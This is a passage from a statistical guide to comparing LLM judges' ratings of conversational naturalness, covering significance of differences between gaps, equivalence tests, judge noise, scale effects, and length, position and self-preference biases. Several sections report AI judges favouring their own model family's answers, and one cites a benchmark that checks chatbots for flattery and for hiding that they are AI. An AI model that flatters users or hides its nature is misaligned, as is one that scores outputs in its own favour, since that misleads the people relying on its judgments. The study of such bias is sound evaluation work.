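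Precise questions may help keep a gap stable across judges, but they don't explain all of these results. Liu and colleagues used checklists and King and Flanigan used a narrow definition, but De Baer and colleagues asked a very broad question, whether an AI had produced the interview, and their main gap held. In Conversation Coach, the broad-sounding quality of authenticity was stable, while the narrower-sounding language pattern was not. Testing whether precision helps would require asking a broad and a precise question about the same conversations, with the same judges, and seeing which gap moves less.

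The number of stable cases also cannot show how often a naturalness gap persists under a new judge, because a team whose result disappears under a second judge may decide not to publish it. Liu and colleagues, Wu and colleagues, and De Baer and colleagues all used additional judges to support their own results, whereas Samanta and colleagues set out to test the judges.

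## Testing whether two judges really disagree about the gap

Finding that the gap between X and Y is statistically significant under judge A but not under judge B does not by itself show that the judges disagree. Gelman and Stern (2006) explain why in *The Difference Between "Significant" and "Not Significant" is not Itself Statistically Significant*.

The standard error of a gap is roughly how much the gap would typically change with a new set of prompts. The gap divided by its standard error is its z-score, and a z-score above 1.96 or below -1.96 is significant at the usual 5% level. The p-value is the probability of a z-score at least as extreme as the observed one if the true gap is zero.

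Two results can have very different p-values, not just borderline ones like 0.049 and 0.051, and still not differ significantly from each other. *Marginally Significant Effects as Evidence for Hypotheses* (Gelman, 2016) gives the example of two independent experiments of equal precision, one with a p-value of 0.005 and the other with 0.2. Most researchers would call the first result strong and dismiss the second. But their z-scores are 2.8 and 1.3, and the difference of 1.5 has a standard error of 1.4, so chance alone could easily produce it.

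### The difference between the gaps

To find out whether the judges disagree, the team has to test the difference between their gaps directly. Suppose X and Y each held one conversation on each of the same 200 prompts. For prompt $i$, let $d_{A,i}$ be judge A's rating of X's conversation minus its rating of Y's, and let $d_{B,i}$ be the same for judge B. The averages of these are the two gaps, $g_A$ and $g_B$. The difference between the gaps is then the average of

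$$e_i=d_{A,i}-d_{B,i}$$

which is positive when judge A favours X more strongly on that prompt than judge B does. With $n$ prompts and a standard deviation of $s_e$ for the $e_i$, the standard error is

$$SE(g_A-g_B)=\frac{s_e}{\sqrt{n}}=\sqrt{SE_A^2+SE_B^2-2\rho\,SE_A\,SE_B}$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation between $d_A$ and $d_B$. It is positive if judges A and B tend to rate X well above Y on the same prompts. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives this formula for two models that answer the same questions, and it also applies to two judges that rate the same conversations.

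Let both judges' per-prompt differences have a standard deviation of 1.2, with a correlation of 0.5. Each gap then has a standard error of $1.2/\sqrt{200}=0.085$. The variance of $e_i$ is $1.44+1.44-2(0.5)(1.44)=1.44$, so the difference between the gaps has a standard error of 0.085 as well. Here are two possible outcomes, with z-scores in brackets:

| | Close case | Wide case |
|---|---|---|
| Gap under judge A | 0.20 (2.4) | 0.30 (3.5) |
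| Gap under judge B | 0.10 (1.2) | 0.02 (0.2) |
| Difference between the gaps | 0.10 (1.2) | 0.28 (3.3) |

Only the wide case shows that the two judges disagree about the gap. In the close case, the 95% interval for the difference between their gaps runs from −0.07 to 0.27, so the two judges could well have the same true gap. Testing each judge separately doesn't distinguish the two cases, because the gap is significant under A and not under B in both.

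Without the correlation term, the standard error would be 0.12 and the z-score in the wide case would drop from 3.3 to 2.3. If the correlation were 0.9 instead of 0.5, the standard error would be 0.038, and even the close case's difference of 0.10 would be significant. A paper that publishes only each judge's gap and standard error therefore doesn't give readers enough to test for disagreement. They can assume a correlation of zero, which is cautious if the true correlation is positive, but they may then miss a real difference.

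The same method works for pairwise comparisons. The team scores each prompt 1 if the judge picks X, 0 if it picks Y and 0.5 for a tie, then subtracts one judge's score from the other's. For example, with no ties, judge A might pick X on 116 of 200 prompts and judge B on 96, giving win rates of 58% and 48%. If A alone picked X on 40 prompts and B alone on 20, the difference of 10 percentage points has a standard error of 3.8 points and a z-score of 2.6. The other 140 prompts, on which the judges agree, give no evidence about which judge favours X more.

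A difference between gaps is often smaller than a gap, and so harder to detect. By Miller's sample-size formula, a team has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 2.8 standard errors. With 200 prompts, that is 0.24 points. To have the same chance of detecting a difference of 0.10 points, the team would need about 1,130 prompts.

### Showing that a gap is absent

Judge B's gap in the wide case is only 0.02 and isn't statistically significant, but that doesn't by itself show that the true gap is zero. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) points out that nothing is detectable if the evaluation is small enough. To show that the gap is absent or negligible, the team needs an equivalence test.

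The first step is to choose the smallest gap that would matter. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, advises researchers to choose and justify this threshold on practical grounds before they see the data. Naturalness has no standard threshold, so a team might ask how large a gap would persuade it to release X instead of Y, given what each costs to run. Suppose it settles on 0.2 points.

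The team then runs two one-sided tests, each at the 5% level. One tests whether the data rule out a true gap of 0.2 or more, and the other whether they rule out −0.2 or less. A shortcut is to compute the 90% interval and check that all of it lies between −0.2 and 0.2. For judge B in the wide case, the interval is

$$0.02\pm1.645\times0.085=-0.12\ \text{to}\ 0.16$$

which passes. The team uses a 90% interval instead of a 95% one because the two tests aren't independent chances to make a mistake. As Lakens (2016) explains, only the test against the nearer limit matters, since if that one succeeds, so does the other.

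The wide case supports the conclusion that there is a gap under judge A, that any gap under judge B is smaller than 0.2, and that the two gaps differ by more than chance explains. It doesn't show that A's gap is large enough to matter, because its 90% interval runs from 0.16 to 0.44.

In the close case, judge B's interval runs from −0.04 to 0.24. It extends past 0.2, so it fails the test, and the team can't say that the gap is absent under B. The difference between the judges is also 0.10 with the same standard error, so it has the same interval and fails the same test. The team has shown neither that the judges disagree nor that they agree to within 0.2 points, and it should report that it doesn't know. Writing "the result held under a second judge" would overstate this evidence as much as writing "the result disappeared".

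A gap can be negligible without being zero. *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) compared ratings of a small model and GPT-4o mini on a 5-point scale, and treated a gap smaller than 0.25 as negligible. The 90% interval for the gap ran from 0.002 to 0.229, so the gap counted as negligible even though the whole interval was above zero. A common rule of thumb, half the standard deviation of the ratings, would have set the threshold at 0.44, so even a gap of 0.4 would have counted as negligible.

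Some papers report the narrowest threshold that their data would have passed. For judge B in the wide case, that threshold is 0.16. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) treats such thresholds as exclusion bounds, which rule out larger effects but don't show that the remaining ones are too small to matter. One of its bounds was 0.427, wide enough that the result counts as inconclusive.

### The same judge, run again

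Part of any disagreement between judges A and B is noise that would also appear if judge A rated everything twice. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) measured this noise for three openly available models: Llama 3.1 70B, a version of DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 32B. Each model judged the same material three times with identical prompts and settings. The temperature, which controls how random a model's word choices are, was 0.6.

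Krippendorff's alpha measured how well each judge agreed with itself. It works like kappa, but it can handle more than two sets of ratings and can treat ratings that are close together as a smaller disagreement than ratings that are far apart. Researchers often treat 0.8 as the threshold for good agreement.

| Task | Llama 3.1 | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a summary contradict its source? | 0.33 | 0.63 | 0.79 |
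| Which chatbot did better in a conversation, or was it a tie? | 0.27 | 0.51 | 0.56 |

On the chatbot conversations, even Qwen gave the same verdict in all three runs only 61.3% of the time. The judges also rated summaries from 1 to 5 on four qualities. All three judges had low self-agreement on fluency, the quality closest to naturalness, but DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen were much steadier on coherence and factual consistency.

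Other judges are more consistent. In *The Necessity of Setting Temperature in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Sleem and colleagues (2026) ran Qwen3-Next-80B and Gemma 3 27B ten times per setting on conversations from the same benchmark, MT-Bench. At a temperature of 1, the judges' self-consistency (where 1 is the best possible) was 0.96 and 0.99 in pairwise comparison, and 0.87 for both when they graded single answers. Asking the judges to reason before answering lowered all four figures, to between 0.82 and 0.96. The two studies measure consistency differently, so their numbers aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that a team should measure its own judge's noise instead of using a figure from another study.

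The gap can be reliable even if a judge's verdicts vary from run to run. In the X and Y example, the standard deviation of 1.2 and the standard error of 0.085 already include this noise, because both are calculated from ratings that contain it. The noise makes the test less sensitive, but the test is still valid.

Repeated calls can recover some of that sensitivity. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates prediction noise, which comes from a model answering the same question differently each time, from data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. Averaging over repeated calls reduces only prediction noise. Suppose that 0.60 of the variance of 1.44 in $e_i$ comes from the judges' run-to-run noise and the other 0.84 doesn't. With $K$ calls per judge for each conversation,

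$$SE(g_A-g_B)=\sqrt{\frac{0.84+0.60/K}{200}}$$

Five judge calls reduce the standard error from 0.085 to 0.069, and no number of calls can reduce it below 0.065. In the close case, the z-score would rise from 1.2 to 1.5 at most, so the team needs more prompts. More judge calls also can't average out the randomness in X and Y, which might have produced quite different conversations from the same prompts. To average that out, each system has to hold several conversations per prompt.

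Miller advises against the simpler fix of setting the temperature to zero, which makes the judge give nearly the same answer each time. A judge that calls a borderline conversation natural 60% of the time would then always call it natural, which hides the uncertainty without removing it. In Miller's worked example with true-or-false answers, removing the randomness triples the variance between questions, from 1/12 to 1/4. A single random run in that example also has a total variance of 1/4, so the deterministic run is no more precise, and repeating it can't help.

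Haldar and Hockenmaier's results on summaries fit this. A majority vote over three runs agreed with the human labels more often than a single run did, by 1.2 to 2.5 percentage points depending on the judge. Switching off the randomness gave scores 0.2 to 0.7 points below the single-run average. They conclude that this hurts performance, but none of the drops is larger than the standard deviation between runs, so the results show only that it doesn't help.

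### What a larger sample leaves untouched

The standard error of 0.085 is right for the claim that X is more natural according to judge A, but it is too small for the claim that X is simply more natural, because it doesn't account for how the gap might have differed with another judge or another wording of the instructions.

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) shows that a larger sample can make a confidence interval from one judge less reliable. Three judges each scored 4,676 matches from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two chatbots' answers, with five wordings of the prompt. Messing treated the average over all fifteen combinations as the true value. A 95% interval from one judge and one wording should contain that value 95% of the time. It did reasonably well with 100 matches, but with 2,000 it contained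 the value only 78% of the time, because the larger sample narrowed the interval around one judge's answer without bringing that answer closer to the average.

Intervals that include only the variation between reruns are narrower still. Terminal-Bench 2.0 tests how well models work in a computer's command line, and its published intervals reflect repeated attempts at the same 89 tasks. These intervals do not overlap for four of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models on the leaderboard. When Messing also included variation between tasks and between the software set-ups the models ran in, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs.

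Not all of Messing's results apply to gaps. In a set of safety ratings, differences between the three judges' average scores made up 43.8% of the variance, but such differences in severity don't affect a gap. A gap depends on whether a judge treats X and Y differently, and Messing notes that the method doesn't yet measure this when a judge scores the systems.

### Conversations, turns and topics

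Some judges rate every turn. If each conversation has ten turns, the team has 2,000 ratings per system, but they are not independent, since a system that sounds stilted in its second message will probably sound stilted in its third. If ratings within a conversation have a correlation of 0.5, treating them as independent would make the standard error too small by a factor of 2.3.

Miller found errors of this kind in real tests. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, accounting for the grouping of questions by passage raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points.

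The remedy is to resample whole prompts. A computer draws 200 prompts at random from the original 200, so that some appear more than once and others not at all. Each prompt brings both conversations, all their turns and both judges' ratings. The computer recalculates the difference between the two judges' gaps, then repeats the procedure several thousand times. The middle 95% of the results is the confidence interval. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) similarly resamples each question together with all its paraphrases. It also compares two samples from the same model, where the true difference is zero. A team could run the same check by comparing judge A's gaps from two separate runs. If the test often finds a disagreement between them, the test is faulty.

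Prompts can be related too. The group chats by Samanta and colleagues covered only ten topics, and a heist may suit one model's style better than plant-based diets do. If so, the team should resample topics, but ten is very few. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) warns that with few groups, standard errors from both the grouped formula and grouped resampling tend to be too small. Writing more chats on the same ten topics would do little to fix this.

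### When there are many judges or many qualities

Four judges form six pairs. If they rate nine qualities, as in the Conversation Coach study, there are 54 differences between gaps to test. Even if none of them is real, on average about 2.7 will be significant at the 5% level.

The simplest correction, Bonferroni, divides the 0.05 threshold by the number of tests. With 54 tests, a p-value has to be below 0.00093. The difference in the wide case has a p-value of 0.00097, so it would narrowly fail. The 0.20 gap under judge A in the close case, with a p-value of 0.018, would fail with as few as three tests. A team that names one quality and one pair of judges in advance needs no correction for that comparison and can present the rest as exploratory. The software library *evalci* (2026) handles paired and grouped comparisons as well as corrections for multiple tests.

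No correction works if the report leaves out some of the tests. Suppose X and Y are equally natural and a team tries ten judges, with the same standard errors and correlations as before. The largest of the ten gaps in X's favour will average about 0.09, purely because the team picked the largest. That is nearly half the gap under judge A in the close case, though it isn't significant by itself. Messing estimates that a developer who tests 27 versions of a model under a single judge and prompt, and publishes only the best, gains an average of 56 points on Chatbot Arena's rating scale.

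### Severity, stretched scales and ceilings

Two judges can also have different gaps because they use the rating scale differently. Suppose a judge's rating of a conversation is

$$r=a+bq$$

where $q$ is the conversation's naturalness, $a$ is how generous the judge is overall and $b$ is how far it spreads its ratings. The gap between X and Y is $b(\bar q_X-\bar q_Y)$. Severity is part of $a$, so it cancels. The spread doesn't. If $b$ is 1 for judge A and 0.5 for judge B, a gap of 0.30 under A will be 0.15 under B, even though both judges put every conversation in the same order.

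A judge's severity no longer cancels out of the gap when ratings reach the end of the scale. Suppose judge A rates four conversations from each system, giving X's 5, 4, 4 and 3 and Y's 4, 4, 3 and 3, for a gap of 0.5. Judge B rates each conversation one point higher but can't go above 5. It gives X's 5, 5, 5 and 4 and Y's 5, 5, 4 and 4, so its gap is only 0.25. This problem will grow as systems improve and more conversations get the top score.

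In *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) used a statistical model to estimate the quality that each of seven judges perceived in a set of summaries. The spread of these estimates differed between judges. For coherence, the estimates rose with the human score under every judge, but more steeply under some than others. Choi and colleagues interpreted this as the judges measuring the same quality on different scales.

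The rating scale also affects what a judge can express. Choi and colleagues had the judges rate the naturalness of dialogue on scales of 3, 5 and 7 points, then estimated how much of the variation in perceived quality reflected real differences between dialogues. The share was 0.57 to 0.87 with 3 points, 0.91 to 0.95 with 5, and 0.81 to 0.95 with 7. These figures measure only precision, so a judge with a high share could still be rating something other than naturalness.

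Scores from different scales aren't interchangeable either. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had six judges rate the same items from 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100, then converted all the scores to a common range. The judges' agreement with themselves across the three scales, where 1 means identical scores, averaged above 0.9 for toxicity but only 0.74 for the open-ended answers in MT-Bench. For one judge, Mistral 7B, the MT-Bench figure was 0.48. The temperature was 1, so some of this disagreement is probably run-to-run noise. Over all tasks, agreement with human raters was highest on the 0 to 5 scale, at 0.85, compared with 0.81 for 0 to 10 and 0.84 for 0 to 100. On MT-Bench, however, it was highest on the 0 to 10 scale. These results are weak support for any one scale, but they are a good reason not to compare judge A's gap on one scale with judge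 B's on another.

If the judges spread their ratings differently, the team can divide each gap by the standard deviation of that judge's per-prompt differences. Suppose judge B compresses everything by half, so that its gap is 0.15 and its standard deviation is 0.6. The standardised gaps are then 0.30/1.2 and 0.15/0.6, both 0.25, so the judges differ only in scale. In the wide case, both standard deviations are 1.2, so the gaps still differ after standardising. Compression would also have to be extreme to turn 0.30 into 0.02. However, a noisier judge has a larger standard deviation and so a smaller standardised gap, even if its average difference is the same. Averaging several calls per judge first reduces this problem.

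Standardising can't correct for uneven spacing between a judge's scores. Suppose that on two prompts judge A gives X 4 and 4, and Y 5 and 2, so X leads by 0.5 on average. Judge B gives Y the same scores but gives X 3 and 3. Y now leads by 0.5, even though both judges rank the four conversations in the same order.

Ranks avoid this problem. The team can count how often each judge rates X's conversation above Y's on the same prompt, which in this example is one time out of two for both judges. If the raw gaps differ but the ranks agree, the judges agree on which conversations are more natural but differ on how much a point means. Ranks ignore the size of each difference, so they shouldn't replace the raw gap when size matters. They also can't distinguish two conversations that both score 5, the top of the scale, however different they are. A team should therefore publish the share of each judge's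 ratings that are 5s.

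## Finding out why the judges differ

Once a team has shown that the gap between X and Y really differs between judges A and B, it can look for the cause. Comparing the judges' severity and the spread of their ratings isn't enough, because a judge's ratings may also depend on things that have little to do with naturalness, such as length, politeness or resemblance to the judge's own writing.

### A model of a rating

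Suppose that judge $J$'s rating of conversation $x$ is

$$r_J(x)=a_J+b_J\,q(x)+\sum_k w_{J,k}\,f_k(x)+\varepsilon_J(x)$$

As before, $a_J$ reflects the judge's severity, $q(x)$ is the conversation's naturalness and $b_J$ is the weight the judge puts on it. Each $f_k(x)$ is some other feature of the text, with weight $w_{J,k}$, and $\varepsilon_J(x)$ is noise. Averaging over each system's conversations and subtracting gives the gap. With $\Delta$ for X's average minus Y's, it is

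$$g_J=b_J\,\Delta q+\sum_k w_{J,k}\,\Delta f_k+\text{noise}$$

Severity has cancelled. Subtracting judge B's gap from judge A's leaves

$$g_A-g_B=(b_A-b_B)\,\Delta q+\sum_k (w_{A,k}-w_{B,k})\,\Delta f_k+\text{noise}$$

The term with $\Delta q$ is the difference in spread from the previous section. The sum shows that a feature makes the judges disagree only if X and Y differ on it and the judges weight it differently. For example, the weight each judge gives to length doesn't affect the gaps if X and Y write equally long messages. If their lengths differ but both judges give length the same weight, both gaps are wrong by the same amount and the team sees no disagreement.

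Suppose length is the only such feature. X's messages average 30 words and Y's average 20, and X is truly more natural by 0.10 points. Judge A adds 0.02 points per word, while judge B subtracts 0.008 points per word.

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| From naturalness | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| From 10 extra words | 0.20 | −0.08 |
| Gap | 0.30 | 0.02 |

These are the gaps from the wide case in the previous section, and neither judge is right. A reader can't tell that from the two gaps alone, because they would be the same if X and Y were equally natural and the weights on length were 0.030 and 0.002.

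The individual ratings help more because the length difference varies from prompt to prompt. The team can plot the judges' disagreement on each prompt, $e_i$, against the number of extra words in X's messages. In the example, the fitted line rises by 0.028 points per extra word and passes through zero where the lengths are equal. If the judges disagreed just as much on prompts where the lengths matched, length would not be the cause.

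A plot like this can also mislead, because long messages tend to be more polite and grammatical too. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, which uses a similar scoring model, measurable features of the texts predicted 46% of the variation in how differently two versions of Google's Gemma scored them. But shortening the texts didn't change the difference, and neither did removing their rhetoric. The plot can suggest a feature, but to test it the team has to change that feature and have both judges rate the texts again.

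Judges also differ in noise. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) reran pairwise comparisons and found that the share of items on which a judge ever changed its verdict varied about 40-fold between judges. Noise doesn't shift a pointwise gap on average, but it pulls a win rate towards 50%, because a judge that picks at random gives each system half the wins.

### Length and assistant-like style

Chatbots usually write longer, politer and more complete messages than people do. Developers train models to write this way, and a judge may favor the same qualities when asked to rate naturalness. That would lower the score of a message like "u open sunday?" from a pharmacy customer.

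Studies report very different levels of length bias. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, added the same harmless filler text to answers and measured how far this biased each judge's verdicts. The bias was 0.547 for Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, and about 0.13 for several releases of MiniMax. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) cites a much larger audit of roughly 541,000 judgments, where the bias towards long answers was below 0.011 for all 21 judges. The studies probably measured different things, so their numbers can't be compared directly. They do suggest that a team shouldn't assume either way whether its judges favour length.

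Adding filler is also a poor way to test a naturalness judge. People rarely put redundant sentences in chat messages, so a judge may be right to lower its rating when one is added, and only a higher rating is clearly a mistake. A better test is to shorten X's messages to the length of Y's while keeping their content, check with a few people that they still read well, and have both judges rate them again. If the difference between the two judges' gaps falls from 0.28 to 0.05, length explains most of that difference.

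The same approach works for style. The team can delete the offer of further help at the end of a message, or the compliment at the start, and leave the rest unchanged. Editing one feature at a time separates style from length, which Samanta and colleagues' transplant experiment couldn't do.

A judge that ignores nearly everything could pass all these tests. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* argues that a valid judge must also change its verdict when a small edit alters the quality being judged. The team should therefore include some edits that clearly make a message less natural, such as rewriting "u open sunday?" in stiffly formal language.

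### Separating family preference from quality

Suppose judge A and system X come from the same developer. A's gap in X's favour might reflect family preference, but X might also be better. A third judge, from a developer with no connection to either system, helps to separate these explanations. Each judge's severity cancels within its own gap. The team can then subtract the third judge's gap from A's. Both judges rated the same conversations, so if they spread their ratings equally, real quality adds the same amount to both gaps and cancels too. The result is A's family preference plus any other difference in the two judges' weights.

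Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *EUDAIMONIA*, had three judges from different developers score identical replies from 26 chatbots. The test isn't about naturalness. It checks whether a chatbot breaks rules against behaviour such as flattery or hiding that it is an AI, and the score is the percentage of checks it fails. Two of the chatbots show how the comparison works:

| | Claude Opus 4.6 judge | GPT-5.4 judge | Gemini 3.1 Pro judge |
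|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash fails | 33.1% | 44.9% | 30.1% |
| GPT-5.4 fails | 34.6% | 43.8% | 35.9% |
| Lead of Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1.5 points | −1.1 points | 5.8 points |

The GPT judge's greater strictness cancels out in the bottom row. Compared with the Claude judge, which is related to neither chatbot, the GPT judge shifts the gap 2.6 points towards GPT-5.4, and the Gemini judge shifts it 4.3 points towards Gemini 3.8 Flash.

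That looks like each judge favouring its own family, but one pair of chatbots isn't enough to establish it. If the Gemini judge favoured its family generally, it should also have been unusually lenient with Gemini 3.1 Pro. It failed that model 6.9 points less often than the Claude judge did, but the gap was 7.7 points for Qwen3-32B, an unrelated model with a similar score.

Huang and colleagues ran the same test of the Claude judge on their whole leaderboard, which has 29 rows because it lists one Claude model under several reasoning settings. The failure rates from the GPT-5.4 judge were about 11 points higher than those from the Claude judge for the seven Claude rows and about 5.5 points higher for the other 22. This suggests a family preference of 5.6 points. The same comparison with the Gemini judge gives 4.3 points.

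But most of the Claude rows have low failure rates, and how far the judges differ depends on how good the chatbot is. The Claude and Gemini judges are within 3 points of each other on every chatbot that fails less than 40% of checks, whichever company made it, and 4 to 11 points apart on the rest. After Huang and colleagues accounted for this, most of the apparent preference was not specific to Claude models, though about 4 points remained in the comparison with the GPT judge. A team testing for family preference should therefore compare its system with unrelated systems of similar quality.

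A small preference can still matter for a particular gap. The three judges ranked the 29 rows almost identically, with correlations of at least 0.96, but Claude Opus 4.6's lead over GPT-4o was 9.5 points under the Claude judge, 5.0 under Gemini and 1.6 under GPT-5.4.

### Gold judgments and a better baseline

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, replaced the single unrelated judge with three and called their pooled verdict the gold judgment. Their model for pairwise comparison resembles the one above. If $\delta$ is how much better the judge's own answer really is and $b$ is the judge's preference for itself, it picks its own answer with probability $\sigma(\delta+b)$, where $\sigma$ is a function that turns any number into a probability. An unbiased judge would do so with probability $\sigma(\delta)$. Their measure, the DBG score, is the average difference:

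$$\text{DBG}=\mathbb{E}\big[\sigma(\delta+b)-\sigma(\delta)\big]$$

In practice this is the judge's win rate for its own answers minus the gold win rate for the same answers. For instance, Qwen2.5-72B's answers had a gold win rate of 54.5% against those of Llama 3.1 70B. With Qwen as the judge, the rate was 52.3%, so if anything Qwen underrated its own answers. Comparing that rate only with the Llama judge's 50.0% would have suggested that Qwen favored them.

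The method depends on the gold judges being right, or at least on their errors canceling out. Chen and colleagues checked them against people on 100 pairs of answers from two Llama models. The win rates were close, at 66% for the gold judges and 63% for the people, but they gave the same verdict on only 74 pairs. With those win rates, chance alone would produce about 54 matches. So the gold judgments are better evidence about an average than about any single pair.

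Random guessing by a weak judge can also look like strong self-preference. Chen and colleagues measured a DBG score of 41.7% for Qwen2.5-0.5B, the smallest model they tested. Its answers were presumably much worse than those of the 70B model it was compared with, but a judge that couldn't tell the difference and picked at random would still give them a win rate near 50%.

In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) designed a baseline to deal with this. They took questions on which the judge's own answer was the worse of two and recorded how likely the judge was to vote for it anyway. They then swapped the judge's answer for another model's answer that had also lost to the same opponent. If the judge errs only because the question is hard, it should vote for the substitute just as often. They count only the extra votes for the judge's own answer as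 self-preference.

With this baseline, only 51% of the re-examined findings stayed statistically significant, and confusion accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference that the earlier methods had measured. On general instructions, for example, Qwen2.5-0.5B gave its own inferior answers 49.8% of its votes but gave the substitutes slightly more, so it showed no self-preference by this measure. Gemma 2 9B still showed self-preference, voting for its own inferior answers 22.9 percentage points more often than for the substitutes.

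Many of these tasks were in mathematics, coding and multiple choice, where an answer is right or wrong. For open-ended tasks, Roytburg and colleagues relied on other models to decide which answer was worse, and a naturalness study would have to do the same or use people. The models were also old by 2026, and newer judges may make fewer mistakes. But the argument for the baseline doesn't depend on which models are used. Before a team says that judge A favours X because the two are related, it should check whether A makes the same mistake for an unrelated system that is as good as X.

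You also can't tell from a model's brand whether it will favour or disfavour its own answers. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave 20 models pairs of answers that two other judges had scored as nearly equal. They counted a model as firmly choosing an answer if it chose the same one in both orders. To measure bias, they took the rate at which a model firmly chose its own answer and subtracted a baseline, the rate at which it firmly chose a designated answer when neither was its own. Eight models significantly favoured their own answers, nine significantly disfavoured them and three did neither. Claude Sonnet 4.5 firmly chose its own answer in 19.3% of pairs, against a baseline of 42.2%. Meituan's LongCat-Flash-Chat did so in 74.1%, against a baseline of 43.4%.

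This baseline shows how consistent a judge is when the order changes. It doesn't control for a judge's preference for a style that its own answers happen to share, so LongCat might rate that style just as highly in another model's answers. The rating scale can also mislead. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, criticise earlier studies for assuming that language models and people spread their ratings in the same way, and offer a statistical method that doesn't make this assumption.

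### Familiar wording

A judge may rate text from its own model family higher without recognising where the text came from. Related models learn from similar data and word things similarly, and a judge may give higher ratings to wording it would have been likely to produce. If so, it should also give higher ratings to an unrelated model that writes the same way.

Chen and colleagues tested the role of wording by having DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both models' answers in the same style. With an "attractive" style, Llama 3.1 8B's DBG score fell from 18.7% to 7.2%, and the 70B version's fell from 3.3% to 1.4%. They also found that training two different models on the same data reduced self-preference in both. Both results fit the familiar-wording explanation, although rewriting may also have evened out differences in quality.

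Wording is a large part of what makes a message natural, so rewriting both systems' messages may erase the real gap along with the bias. The gap between the rewritten conversations therefore no longer measures how natural X and Y are, and the team should look only at whether the judges still disagree. If the judges' gaps no longer differ after rewriting, the judges were disagreeing about wording.

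### Order and format of presentation

In pairwise comparison, judges can disagree because the order of the conversations affects one of them more. In a 2026 study posted on the forum LessWrong, Menon measured this effect on the realism win rate, the share of comparisons in which a judge finds a synthetic transcript more realistic than one from real use. The study used Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 as judges on two sets of 300 comparisons. Placing the synthetic transcript second instead of first raised its win rate by 30 to 43 percentage points with Sonnet as the judge and by 7 to 9 with Opus.

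An effect of that size can create a judge-dependent gap where there is no real difference. Suppose X and Y are equally natural and the team always shows X second. If judge A picks the second conversation regardless of content on 40% of prompts and splits evenly on the rest, X's win rate is $0.40+0.60\times0.5=70\%$. With a judge that does this on only 8% of prompts, X's win rate is 54%. Running every pair in both orders brings X's win rate back to 50% with both judges.

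When there is a real gap, swapping the order doesn't fully repair it. If a judge follows position on a share $p$ of prompts and would give X a win rate of $W_c$ on content alone, its average over both orders is

$$W=\tfrac{1}{2}p+(1-p)\,W_c$$

With $W_c$ at 70%, the measured result is 62% for the judge with $p=0.40$ and 68.4% for the one with $p=0.08$. The two judges agree about every conversation, but the measured gap is smaller for the one that follows position more often.

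Menon also had the same judges rate each transcript alone, from 0 to 10. No synthetic transcript averaged higher than any real one, so these scores predict a win rate of 0% for the synthetic transcripts. When the judges compared transcripts in pairs, with the order balanced, the synthetic ones won 28% to 45% of comparisons under Sonnet and 4.4% to 7% under Opus. By the formula, Sonnet's position bias would produce a win rate of at most about 21%, so it can't explain the whole discrepancy. Menon suggests that the judges became less certain when they saw a second transcript. The study used only ten synthetic and ten real transcripts and two judges from one developer, so the exact percentages may not hold for other material.

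Yang, Hou and Yang found milder effects of order on short answers. Reversing the order changed 32% of verdicts for their smallest judge and 11.7% to 14.7% for the MiniMax releases. In a separate experiment, their program recorded a vote for the first answer whenever it couldn't read a judge's first reply. Votes recorded this way look like a preference for the first position, so a team should count its unreadable replies before attributing that preference to the judge.

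The answer format can affect a judge's scores even when it sees one text at a time. *Judge Circuits* (2026) reports that the same model gives systematically different scores when it answers on a scale from 1 to 5 than when it answers true or false. If A and B used different formats, or if a program converted their replies differently, the team should make these the same before testing anything else.

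### Different readings of "natural"

Two judges may detect the same features in a conversation and still disagree about what counts as natural. One may take "natural" to mean free of errors, and the other may take it to mean casual. In the model, they put different weights on parts of naturalness itself, so neither is necessarily biased.

There seems to be little direct evidence about how judges interpret the word. The closest comes from a rule in EUDAIMONIA that forbids a chatbot to use "intentional human speech", meaning artificial hesitations or very casual language meant to make it seem human. To apply the rule, a judge has to decide whether casual language serves that purpose. Agreement between the judges, measured by kappa, was 0.42 for Claude and GPT, 0.55 for Claude and Gemini, and only 0.24 for GPT and Gemini. For flattery, it was at least 0.68 for every pair. People also found the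 speech rule difficult, with two human raters agreeing on 75% of replies, the lowest figure for any of the nine rules.

Huang and colleagues offer a plausible reason. They revised the wording of their rules until Claude's verdicts matched what they meant, so other judges may have applied the same wording differently. On the speech rule, Claude and Gemini each agreed with the human raters on 82.5% of comparisons, while GPT-5.4 agreed on 62.5%. These percentages are rough because each judge had only 40 comparisons per rule. A team could easily cause the same problem by writing its naturalness prompt while looking at judge A's ratings and then giving that prompt to judge B.

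If the judges differ because they interpret naturalness differently, their disagreement should be consistent, unlike noise. *Evaluative Fingerprints* (Nasser, 2026) found more generally that judges were consistent with themselves but not with each other. The disagreement should also be concentrated in conversations where the interpretations conflict, such as templated call-centre scripts.

To test whether the judges interpret "naturalness" differently, the team can give both a definition with examples, or replace the single question with three: whether someone would plausibly write this in this context, whether the phrasing is templated, and whether it sounds human. If the judges agree on each of these questions but not on the overall rating, they are combining the answers differently.

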